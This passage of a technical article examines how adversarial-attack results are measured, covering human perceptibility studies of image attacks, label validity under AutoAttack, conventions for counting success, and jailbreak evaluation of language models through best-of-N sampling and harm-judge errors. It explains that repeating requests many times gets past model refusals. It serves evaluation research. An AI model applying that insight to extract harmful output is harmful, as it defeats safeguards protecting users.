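| 0.05 to 0.15 | Significant difference | Passes |

The study in the upper row is too imprecise to support a conclusion, although its attack would pass an ordinary test. In the lower row, people rate real images slightly higher, but the difference is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

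The team based the margin of 0.2 on simulations. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants for each of the first three attacks and recorded how the average rating of the real images varied. For one attack it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, about 0.2 either side of the overall average. The margin therefore reflects ordinary variation between groups of raters, and a gap of 0.2 isn't necessarily the point where people start to notice an alteration. The exact margin doesn't affect the results, because every gap was more than five times as large.

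### Six attacks, none imperceptible

SemAdv is the hue and saturation shift by Hosseini and Poovendran. AdvPP and ACA both use diffusion models, as DiffAttack does.

| Attack | Participants | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
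| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test, whose null hypothesis was a gap above 0.2, with a p-value of 1.000 for each. A one-sided p-value that close to 1 means that the reverse test, with a null hypothesis of a gap of at most 0.2, would reject very strongly. This is good evidence that people could tell these images apart from real ones. Failing the equivalence test would not be enough to show this on its own, just as a non-significant result in an ordinary test doesn't show that the images look the same.

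A seventh study, with another 50 participants, covered the style-changing transfer attack by Liu and colleagues. The attack had the smallest gap, 1.01, but it also failed the test. Only 108 of its 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled the model.

The attacks are better ranked by the gap between the average ratings of real and altered images than by the altered images' ratings alone, because ratings of the real photographs changed too. Those fell from about 0.9 or 1.0 in the first four studies to 0.59 for AdvPP and 0.72 for ACA. Participants in those two studies also took longer over each image. People seem to become less sure of real photographs when the altered images are harder to spot. SemAdv's altered images were rated higher than ACA's, but ACA has the smaller gap.

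*SCOOTER* concludes that success against the model doesn't correlate with imperceptibility, but in its own table, the attacks that succeed more often tend to produce images with lower mean ratings. The rank correlation is −0.83, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Natural Color Fool has by far the highest success rate and the least convincing images. Six attacks are too few to establish a general rule, but one would expect this pattern if larger changes fool a robust model more often and are also easier to see.

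The test was also strict. Participants knew that they were looking for edits, and they could earn a place on a leaderboard by rating images correctly. Under the instructions, unusual colouring, social-media filters and even conversion to grey counted as modifications. Someone looking at the same pictures for another reason might notice much less. The participants had a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. All six attacks targeted one model, and subtler changes might have fooled an undefended one.

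### The label test that SCOOTER left out

Participants didn't identify what the pictures showed, so the study tested the second and third conditions of its definition but not the first. Its success rates therefore don't measure how often the attacks validly succeeded. Natural Color Fool's rate of valid success could be anywhere from zero to 92.2%. Its failure in the imperceptibility test doesn't narrow that range, because people may still recognise an object after an obvious recolouring.

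Another experiment in the study offers a clue about the labels. The team tested four networks on the successful images. These networks had no adversarial training, and each had classified about 99% of the originals correctly.

| Attack | Lowest accuracy among the four networks | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 93.1% | 95.7% |
| Natural Color Fool | 65.6% | 91.6% |
| ACA | 26.6% | 36.3% |

If another network still identifies the original object in nine out of ten recoloured pictures, the object is probably still recognisable in most of them. The ACA result could mean that the images transfer well to other networks or that they no longer show the original object. The researchers favour the first explanation, but they also describe ACA's output as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Asking people to name the objects in the images would settle which explanation is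 right.

### Image-quality scores

Many papers on unrestricted attacks report only automatic quality scores, which are much cheaper than human studies. SCOOTER compares several of these scores with people's ratings of the same images.

One common score, the Fréchet distance, measures how far apart two sets of images are by comparing the statistics of their neural-network features. A lower value should mean more realistic images. Natural Color Fool, which had the widest gap in the human study, got the best score at 147. AdvPP, which had the smallest gap of the six, got the worst at 1,865. When the team combined eight scores into a points total, Natural Color Fool again came first with 31 points, and AdvPP had 17.

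Sample size may explain part of this reversal. The Fréchet distance tends to be higher for smaller sets of images, and the team scored only the successful ones. Natural Color Fool had over 2,700 of them, SemAdv about 420 and AdvPP only about 240. SemAdv ranked first and AdvPP second on the kernel distance, a related score designed to avoid this bias. That ranking agrees better with people's judgments, although Natural Color Fool still ranked ahead of ACA and DiffAttack. A score that depends on the number of successful images is a particularly poor way to compare attacks whose success rates range from 8% to 92%.

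Other scores compare each altered image directly with its original. The team tested 15 of these, including the widely used SSIM and LPIPS, by correlating them with people's average rating of each image. The most consistent was TOPIQ, a learned quality measure. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but at most 0.14 for the other four attacks, including a slightly negative value for cAdv. A better SSIM or LPIPS score than rival attacks is therefore weak evidence about whether people would notice the changes. The same applies to AdvDiffuser's advantage on measures of visual similarity, mentioned earlier.

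The team also gave the rating task to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images. It rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real and 94.7% of Natural Color Fool's images as modified, but it rated only 61.4% of ACA's images and 29.5% of AdvPP's as modified. Its average rating for AdvPP was 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, whereas people's average was −0.52. Running the model on a full set of 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a human study. That makes it a useful first filter for attacks with obvious faults, but an attack whose images it rates as real still needs a test with people. A newer model may detect more of the altered images.

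None of these scores measures whether the original label still applies, either. The Fréchet distance doesn't pair each altered image with its original, so turning an orange into a convincing lemon could improve an attack's score.

### Norm-bounded images can be easy to detect

Whether an altered image still counts is also a question for norm-bounded attacks. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) tested whether a simple program could recognise AutoAttack's images. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break a picture down into coarse and fine wave patterns, and records the strength of each. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then classifies the picture as clean or attacked. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for a version that uses only the image and has no access to the network.

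| Attack | Success against the network | Attacked images the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94.4% | 10.3% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56.4% | 26.3% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 42.7% |

The detector caught every AutoAttack image at RobustBench's budget, but Lorenz and colleagues' other accuracy figures imply that about 7 in every 100 images it flagged were clean. It did little better than guessing against DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

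The network had no adversarial training, which probably explains much of the contrast. Very small changes are enough to fool such a network. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack try to change the image no more than necessary, whereas AutoAttack can use its whole budget. Against a well-defended model, a minimum-distance attack would need larger changes and might be easier to detect. The attacks also didn't try to evade the detector, although an attacker who knew about it would.

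Detection was less reliable at 4/255, the smaller budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, the same type of detector missed 0.7% of the AutoAttack images at 8/255 but 17% at 4/255. A version that also used the network's internal features missed 0.3% at either budget.

Lorenz and colleagues argue that the 8/255 budget is unrealistically strong and suggest that AutoAttack changes images beyond reasonable class boundaries. Their experiment supports only part of this. It shows that a program can detect the changes, but no person looked at the images, so it provides no evidence that the correct label had changed.

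### When 8/255 changes the answer

At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two images that had fooled his multi-resolution defence with changes of at most 8/255. The model classified an altered image of a house as a road and an altered image of the sea as a mountain. When Fort gave the audience a short list of classes to choose from, most people chose the same classes as the model.

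The demonstration shows that a perturbation of 8/255 can sometimes change what people see, but not how often this happens. Fort chose the two examples himself, and they favour his own defence, since a model that makes the same mistakes as people looks better than one that simply fails. Giving people a short list of answers can also steer them, particularly if the list includes the attacker's target. His note doesn't say how many people took part or what they answered for the unaltered pictures.

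A much better estimate comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained the WideResNet-94-16 that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table with 73.71% robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, labelled the attacked version of each of these images. The three people also rated their confidence in each label, and later labelled the unaltered versions.

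Raters were right about 64% of the time on the attacked images, 25% less often than on the unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of its four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the model. These images are like the orange that turned into a lemon, but made with a small perturbation budget. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

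Removing the 727 images changes the model's score:

| Test set | Correct under attack | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 7,371 | 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Without the invalid images | 7,371 | 9,273 | 79.49% |

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would classify 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked images correctly. This assumes that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, which nobody showed them. The estimate is close to the limit of about 90% on robust accuracy that the researchers had extrapolated from their training runs. The agreement is suggestive, but both numbers depend on strong assumptions.

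The study's main weakness is that it had only three raters, all of whom knew the dataset well and belonged to the team that had built the model. The validity rule also depends only on the attacked version of each picture. The model gets 632 test images wrong without any attack, and the raters misread some unaltered pictures too, so some of the 727 may have been unclear from the start. A different rule would change the count, but only a far more lenient one could make the problem disappear.

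The 79.49% isn't quite the model's robust accuracy against label-preserving changes either. AutoAttack searches for any change within the budget that produces a wrong answer, without checking whether the object stays recognisable. When it produces an invalid image, a milder change to the same photograph might have fooled the model while leaving the object clear. Dropping the photograph from the test means that this possible failure isn't counted.

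The share of invalid images probably depends on the model. Faint patterns that mean nothing to people can make an undefended network misclassify an image. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on highly robust models tend to produce pictures with no clear object or an object of the wrong class. If so, the assumption that changes within ε preserve an image's class is least reliable for the models at the top of the leaderboard, and we can't simply apply the correction measured on this model to weaker ones.

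AutoAttack causes 2,629 errors on this model, or 26.3% of the test images, but only 1,902 of them (19.0% of the test images) are valid, meaning that the altered image keeps its original label. The share of images with a valid attack could still be as high as 26.3% if the other 727 images also have a label-preserving change that fools the model. An unrestricted attack that reports only valid successes would be at a disadvantage compared with the uncorrected 26.3%, because up to 7.3 points of that figure come from altered images that would fail the unrestricted attack's label test.

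## How successes are counted

Two papers can report different success rates even if they use the same model, goal and permitted set and get the same result on every image. One may divide the number of successes by the number of test images, and the other by the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack. Papers also differ in how they combine the results of several attacks, or several attempts, on one image.

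### All images or only the correct ones

Let A be a model's accuracy on unaltered images and R its robust accuracy, both as shares of all the test images. The "success rate" of an untargeted attack can mean either of two things:

Success over all images = 1 − R

Success over initially correct images = (A − R) / A

The second formula assumes that every image the model gets wrong without an attack stays wrong under attack. A rate S of this kind converts back to robust accuracy as R = A · (1 − S).

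Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) use the first formula in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, the corrected paper on the multi-resolution defence. AutoAttack lowers the defence's CIFAR-100 accuracy from 64.1% to 47.9%, which they call a 52% success rate. That figure includes the 35.9% of images that the model misclassifies without any attack. AutoAttack caused errors on about 25% of the images the model had classified correctly.

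The last two columns below apply both formulas to their results.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Success over all images | Success over initially correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 88.9% | 61.8% | 38.2% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 64.1% | 47.9% | 52.1% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive PGD | 88.9% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive PGD | 64.1% | 13.8% | 86.2% | 78.5% |

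AutoAttack looks more successful on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 by the first count, but less successful by the second. The two counts differ by R(1 − A)/A, where A is the model's ordinary accuracy and R is its robust accuracy, so the difference shrinks as A approaches 100% or R approaches zero. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 93.68% accuracy before the attack and 73.71% under it, which gives a success rate of 26.3% by the first count and 21.3% by the second.

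There are reasonable arguments for both conventions. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) supports the first by explaining that an attacker can return an already misclassified image unchanged and succeed by definition. The network in that paper classified 76% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures correctly, so an attack that did nothing would have scored 24%. The researchers therefore tested only on the correctly classified pictures. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine sound, video and text, does the same so that the model's ordinary errors don't inflate the success rate.

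Counting only the initially correct images isolates the effect of the attack, but it can make a poor model look good. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% under an attack, and another's falls from 70% to 50%. The attack breaks 37% of the first model's correct answers and 29% of the second's, yet the second model gets more images wrong under attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) avoids this problem by defining both a success rate over initially correct images and an accuracy over all images.

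For a randomised model, the conversion between the two rates is only approximate. The multi-resolution defence, for example, may misclassify an image on one run and get it right on the next because of its random noise. Suppose it classifies 64 of 100 images correctly before the attack and 48 under it, but got four of those 48 wrong the first time. The defence has then misclassified 20 of the original 64 under attack, or 31%, while the formula gives 25%. It might have misclassified some of those 20 on a second run even without an attack. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues attacked every image, including those the defence had misclassified in the clean test, which the original evaluation had skipped.

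Averaging across classes can also change the success rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), which studies attacks on radar image recognition, counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, then averages the rates of the classes. If an attack fools the model on 9 of 90 images in one class and 9 of 10 in another, the average is 50%, although the attack fooled the model on only 18% of the images.

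Some papers count any misclassification as a success, while others require the attack to find it within a fixed number of queries to the model. *Back in Black* (2021) compares two untargeted attacks on the same ImageNet network, with published success rates of 92.2% and 100%. The attack with the 100% rate is not necessarily stronger, because the two rates may be based on different definitions of success.

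### How much a hundred images can show

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on 100 images per dataset. If the model gets 14 of 100 images right under an attack, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for its robust accuracy against that attack runs from about 8% to 22%.

The CIFAR-100 result is reported as 13.8 ± 2.1, which looks much more precise. The 2.1 is the standard deviation over ten runs of the randomised defence, so it measures how much the result varies when the noise changes, but not how much it would vary with a different hundred images.

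The wider interval affects some of the earlier comparisons involving this defence. The choice of test images could also explain part of the gap between Fort's preliminary accuracy of more than 20% and the corrected 14%. AutoAttack's 47.9% has an interval of about 38% to 58%, which includes the 42.66% of RobustBench's best CIFAR-100 model. Even without the problems in the original evaluation, 100 images would have been too few to establish a record. The wider interval doesn't undermine the fall from 47.9% to 13.8%, because the two intervals don't come close to overlapping.

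With n images and a measured share p, a common approximation to the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 14% correct out of 100 images, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 21%, which is close enough to the exact interval. With 10,000 images, a hundred times as many, the interval is ten times narrower, at 13.3% to 14.7%. But for 0 correct out of 100, the approximation gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any accuracy above zero. The exact interval is 0% to 3.6%.

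*Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) argues against using the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, on small tests of language models. It also finds that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, perform poorly on small tests. It recommends Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods better suited to small samples. The same statistical reasoning applies to small tests on images.

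### Several attacks in one table

Papers on defences often list a model's error rate under each of several attacks. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library of attacks, gives an invented example with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99%. An attacker would choose the third attack, but a reader might conclude from the list that the defence works because it resists most of the attacks.

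Taking the worst rate in the list is better, but it can still understate the danger, because different attacks may succeed on different images. Goodfellow shows this with two images and two attacks:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| 2 | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Error rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

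Suppose two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images. The model's error rate under the worst single attack is 50%, but an attacker who can try both will fool it on every image. If 100 attacks each fool the model on a different one of 100 images, a table with one row per attack will show a 1% error rate in every row, while an attacker with access to all of them will succeed on every image.

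The two calculations differ only in their order. Let e(i, j) be 1 if attack j fools the model on image i, and 0 otherwise. Then

Worst row = max over j of (1/N) · Σᵢ e(i, j)

Per-image worst case = (1/N) · Σᵢ max over j of e(i, j)

Robust accuracy corresponds to the per-image figure, which counts an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it. AutoAttack counts successes this way, and so does an evaluation that runs one attack from many random starts and counts the image as lost if any start succeeds.

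A published list of error rates isn't enough to calculate the per-image figure, which is at least the largest rate and at most the sum of the rates (or 100%, if the sum is larger). Three attacks with error rates of 30%, 25% and 20% could together break anything from 30% to 75% of the images.

Combining attacks may lower accuracy only slightly in practice. Zhang and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on the multi-resolution defence, which left 13.8% and 15.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Together, the attacks left 13.6%. They evidently break nearly the same images, though one can't infer this from the separate rates.

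Goodfellow's method assumes that the attacker can try several attacks and see which one worked. A white-box attacker can do this on a private copy of the model. An attacker who has little time, or who would lose their account after a few suspicious queries, may not be able to. All the attacks in the combination must also belong to the same threat model. If one of them is unrestricted, the combined rate no longer describes a norm-bounded attacker.

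### Repeated attempts

Resubmitting a failed attack is pointless unless the classifier is randomised. If a randomised model classifies an altered image correctly with probability p on each independent try, the probability that it does so on all N tries is

p^N

If a model has a probability p = 90% of being right on each try, it has a 35% chance of being right on all ten of ten tries. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. The defence's accuracy fell as the number of tries grew, while the accuracy of a version that used the same noise every time stayed constant.

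A robust accuracy for a randomised model therefore needs to be reported with the number of tries. The 13.8% for the multi-resolution defence is an average over ten runs. If Zhang and colleagues had counted an image as lost whenever the model failed on it in any of the ten runs, the figure would have been the same or lower.

The number of attempts matters even more for language models, because their output is usually partly random. Researchers test whether a model will comply with harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse, and call a successful attempt a jailbreak. The attack success rate is normally the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded, so it depends on how many attempts each request gets.

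These tests also lack an agreed counterpart to ε. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that, for an image classifier, limiting changes to ε is a rough way to preserve the correct answer. But a language model shouldn't give a harmful response to any input, so there is no original meaning to preserve and no obvious limit on what the attacker may write. Researchers nearly always leave the set of permitted inputs unbounded, which makes attacks and defences harder to compare.

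### The best of 392 against a single response

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its own quantity accurately. They liken failing the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

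A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for a new jailbreak method and 0.31 for an older one on the same model. For the new method, they generated 392 responses to each request, used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if that response was harmful. For the older method, they generated only one response per request.

If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

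1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1% and K = 392, this is 98%. So a request that almost never gets a harmful response would almost always count as a success under the first rule, but almost never under the second. The formula slightly overstates the first rate because the scoring program may pick the wrong response, though this made only a modest difference in Chouldechova and colleagues' tests. The new method may still be better than the old one, but we can't tell from 0.89 and 0.31. A fairer comparison would give the old method 392 attempts too.

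Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repeating a request works without any jailbreak method. A large study had compared 17 methods on eight models, counting a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. It tried the plain requests, its baseline, only once each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, the study reported a success rate of 0.31 for the baseline and 0.88 for the best method. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain requests 50 times each, with settings that made the responses vary a lot, the success rate was 0.83. Most of the other methods had scored below 0.6 on that model.

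The 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable because the two teams used different programs to decide which responses were harmful. The result also comes from one old model and may not hold for current ones. Still, it is a good reason to give the baseline as many attempts as the method under test.

The average success rate for one attempt is not enough to predict the rate for many attempts. In the invented example below, Method A always works on 30% of the requests and never on the rest, while Method B has a 10% chance of working per attempt on every request.

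| Attempts per request | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 30% | 65% |
| 50 | 30% | 99% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect within one model. As they made its responses more varied, the success rate for a single attempt mostly stayed near 0.2, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose. Many requests had gone from almost no chance of success per attempt to a small chance, which has little effect on the single-attempt rate but adds up over 49 attempts.

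Rankings can reverse in real tests too. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The method with the lower success rate for a single attempt had the higher rate by 15 attempts.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the success rate for many attempts from a smaller number. They assume that the success probabilities of the different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If F(n) is the share of requests with no success after n attempts, the share after a larger number N is approximately

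F(N) ≈ F(n) · (n/N)^α

where α comes from fitting the distribution to the observed results. A small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, so further attempts help slowly. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, for example, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 84%. In their tests, predictions of the rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The fitted α applies only to that combination of requests, method, model and scoring program.

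Other researchers count an attack as successful only if every attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this rule to measure how reliable a jailbreak is. If each of ten attempts has a 50% chance of working, the expected success rate is 99.9% when one success is enough and 0.1% when all ten must succeed. More attempts raise the first rate and lower the second.

Even a named rule can be ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use "Top-1" both for the share of requests on which at least one of several prompts works and for the success rate of the best single prompt. These correspond to Goodfellow's two calculations, and on his two-image example the first would give 100% and the second 50%.

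### When the judge makes mistakes

A researcher can check whether an image classifier gave a wrong answer just by comparing its label with the image's original one. It is harder to decide whether the original label still fits the altered image, as the human studies showed. Deciding whether a language model's response is harmful also takes judgment, and researchers usually leave it to a program called a judge, which is often another language model.

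A judge can miss harmful responses or flag harmless ones. Let α now be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it flags. For one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of 0.50 and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. These numbers imply the following error rates:

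| | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Judge's accuracy | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 0.46 |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.60 |

Model B looks less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily. This can happen even when the same judge scores both models and is equally accurate on both. A researcher who knows the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on each model can recover the true success rate as (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 0.50 in both rows.

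Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

False alarms matter more when an attack makes repeated attempts, because a single false alarm is enough for a failed request to be counted as a success. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses has a 32% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 392, and a 63% chance in a set of 1,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied the problem with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models. It found that a method that generates many responses and keeps any that the judge flags benefited disproportionately from false alarms.

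The study proposes multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. A reported rate of 80% with a precision of 50% would become 40%. This removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses that the judge missed, so the corrected rate can be too low.

Its main claim, that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip, comes from a test that was much harder than an ordinary set of responses because it left out obvious refusals. People labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful, since labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection that was half harmful and half harmless. The result is good evidence that judges do badly on the cases most likely to inflate a success rate, but it doesn't measure their overall accuracy.

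The requests themselves can introduce error. In the study of 17 methods, one category had ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, would be borderline in seven and would clearly be allowed in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, even if the judge correctly recognises every response that complies.

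### What a test with no successes can prove

A success rate can be too high for all these reasons. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers the opposite case and works out how much a rate of zero can establish. (Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail.) Kaur accepts the criticisms by Chouldechova and colleagues but disagrees with those who conclude that safety tests are nearly worthless.

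Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to 520 requests, the size of one widely used public test. If the true rate of harmful responses is p and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^520. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

| True rate of harmful responses | Chance of none in 520 requests |
|---|---|
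| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. An evaluator needs 299 requests to keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5% if the true rate is 1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%. Comparing two models is harder still. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would require about 3,700 requests per model.

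These limits apply only to what the test measured. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful responses, the 0.57% limit on flagged responses becomes a limit of about 0.72% on harmful ones. The limit also covers only requests like those in the test, made in the same way. A stronger attack could succeed much more often.

The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent, but test designers often write many variations on the same few templates. A standard correction divides the number of requests by

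1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the average number of requests per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten requests per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 requests carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur notes that this is only an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model counts harmful results by request rather than by response. The company tested 328 requests and found that four of them (1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%) produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers generated five responses to each request, or 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number that were harmful. Without that number, nobody can calculate the rate per response, which would be more relevant to users because they receive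 individual responses.

When a human expert attacks a model a hundred times, learning from each attempt before making the next, Kaur counts the whole series as one trial because the later attempts depend on the earlier ones. For a second trial, someone would have to start again without using what the first series revealed.

Kaur also argues that a high success rate doesn't make a procedure a good test. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a new model is substantial evidence that the model is acceptable, because failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If it succeeds against 90% of both kinds, a failure is no evidence either way. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a procedure succeeds against models known to be acceptable, which Kaur concedes is difficult to estimate.

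## What a mixed table can and cannot show

A targeted, unrestricted attack differs from an untargeted, norm-bounded reference result in two ways that usually have opposite effects on the success rate. Requiring a specific answer tends to lower it, and removing the limit on perturbation size tends to raise it. The two printed percentages don't show which effect was larger, so the net bias could be in either direction.

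For a single model, let U be the success rate of an untargeted attack at the reference budget, T the rate of a targeted attack at the same budget, and F the rate of a targeted attack with no norm limit. Then

F − U = (T − U) + (F − T)

For ideal attackers, the first bracket is zero or negative. The second is zero or positive if the unrestricted attacker can still make every small change that the norm allows. Many unrestricted attackers can't make all of these changes. For example, a recolouring attack can't add a fine speckle, so F can be lower than T too.

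The three models below are invented. A paper reports its own results for models B and C, each under a different attack, beside a reference result for model A. The right-hand column, which the paper doesn't include, shows the results all three models would get on A's test.

| Model | Attack in the printed table | Printed success rate | Success rate on A's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Untargeted, 8/255 | 40% | 40% |
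| B | Targeted, unrestricted | 70% | 20% |
| C | Targeted, unrestricted | 25% | 60% |

The printed rates make B look like the weakest model and C the most robust. On A's test, the order is exactly the reverse. Splitting the difference into its two parts shows how this can happen:

| Model | U | T | F | Effect of the goal | Effect of the limit | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20% | 5% | 70% | −15 points | +65 points | +50 points |
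| C | 60% | 10% | 25% | −50 points | +15 points | −35 points |

C makes many mistakes under small changes but rarely predicts the class the attacker chose. B resists small changes well but fails under large ones.

No fixed correction can make the results in a mixed table comparable. Subtracting 50 points gives the right figure for B but −25% for C, whose true figure is 60%. Multiplying by two sevenths also works for B but turns C's 25% into 7%. Finding the right correction for a model requires running the missing test on it, which makes the correction unnecessary. Differences in access to the model, the label test and the way of counting would require further corrections.

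A mixed table does support a conclusion if every difference between the tests makes the attacker's task harder on the model that does worse. Suppose a targeted attack at 4/255 succeeds on 60% of the test images for model D. Each of those successes is also an untargeted success within 8/255, so the attack success rate for D on A's test would be at least 60%. That is worse than A's measured 40%, although a stronger attack on A might eliminate the difference.

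### Stronger attack, weaker model, broken defence

Readers of a mixed table may conclude that the new attack is stronger, that the model it fooled is weaker than the others, or that the model's defence is broken. These claims need different evidence.

To show that one attack is stronger than another, a researcher has to run both on the same model and images, with the same goal, permitted set and access, and count successes in the same way. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, describes a comparison in which the images differed. On one adversarially trained model, DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, gave a success rate of 39% for a single-step attack and 16.3% for the many-step version, which earlier work had found to be much stronger. DEEPSEC had tested each attack on the defended model using only the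 images from that attack that already fooled an undefended one. The single-step attack had 134 such images and the many-step attack had 1,000, so the percentages correspond to about 52 and 163 successes.

"Stronger" also needs a definition when there is no size limit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), by Chen, Mao and colleagues, describes the contest that Liu and colleagues won. Its figures imply that in the final round the runner-up fooled the target model on about 92% of the images, and Liu and colleagues on about 78%. Liu and colleagues still came first because the human referees gave their pictures higher scores.

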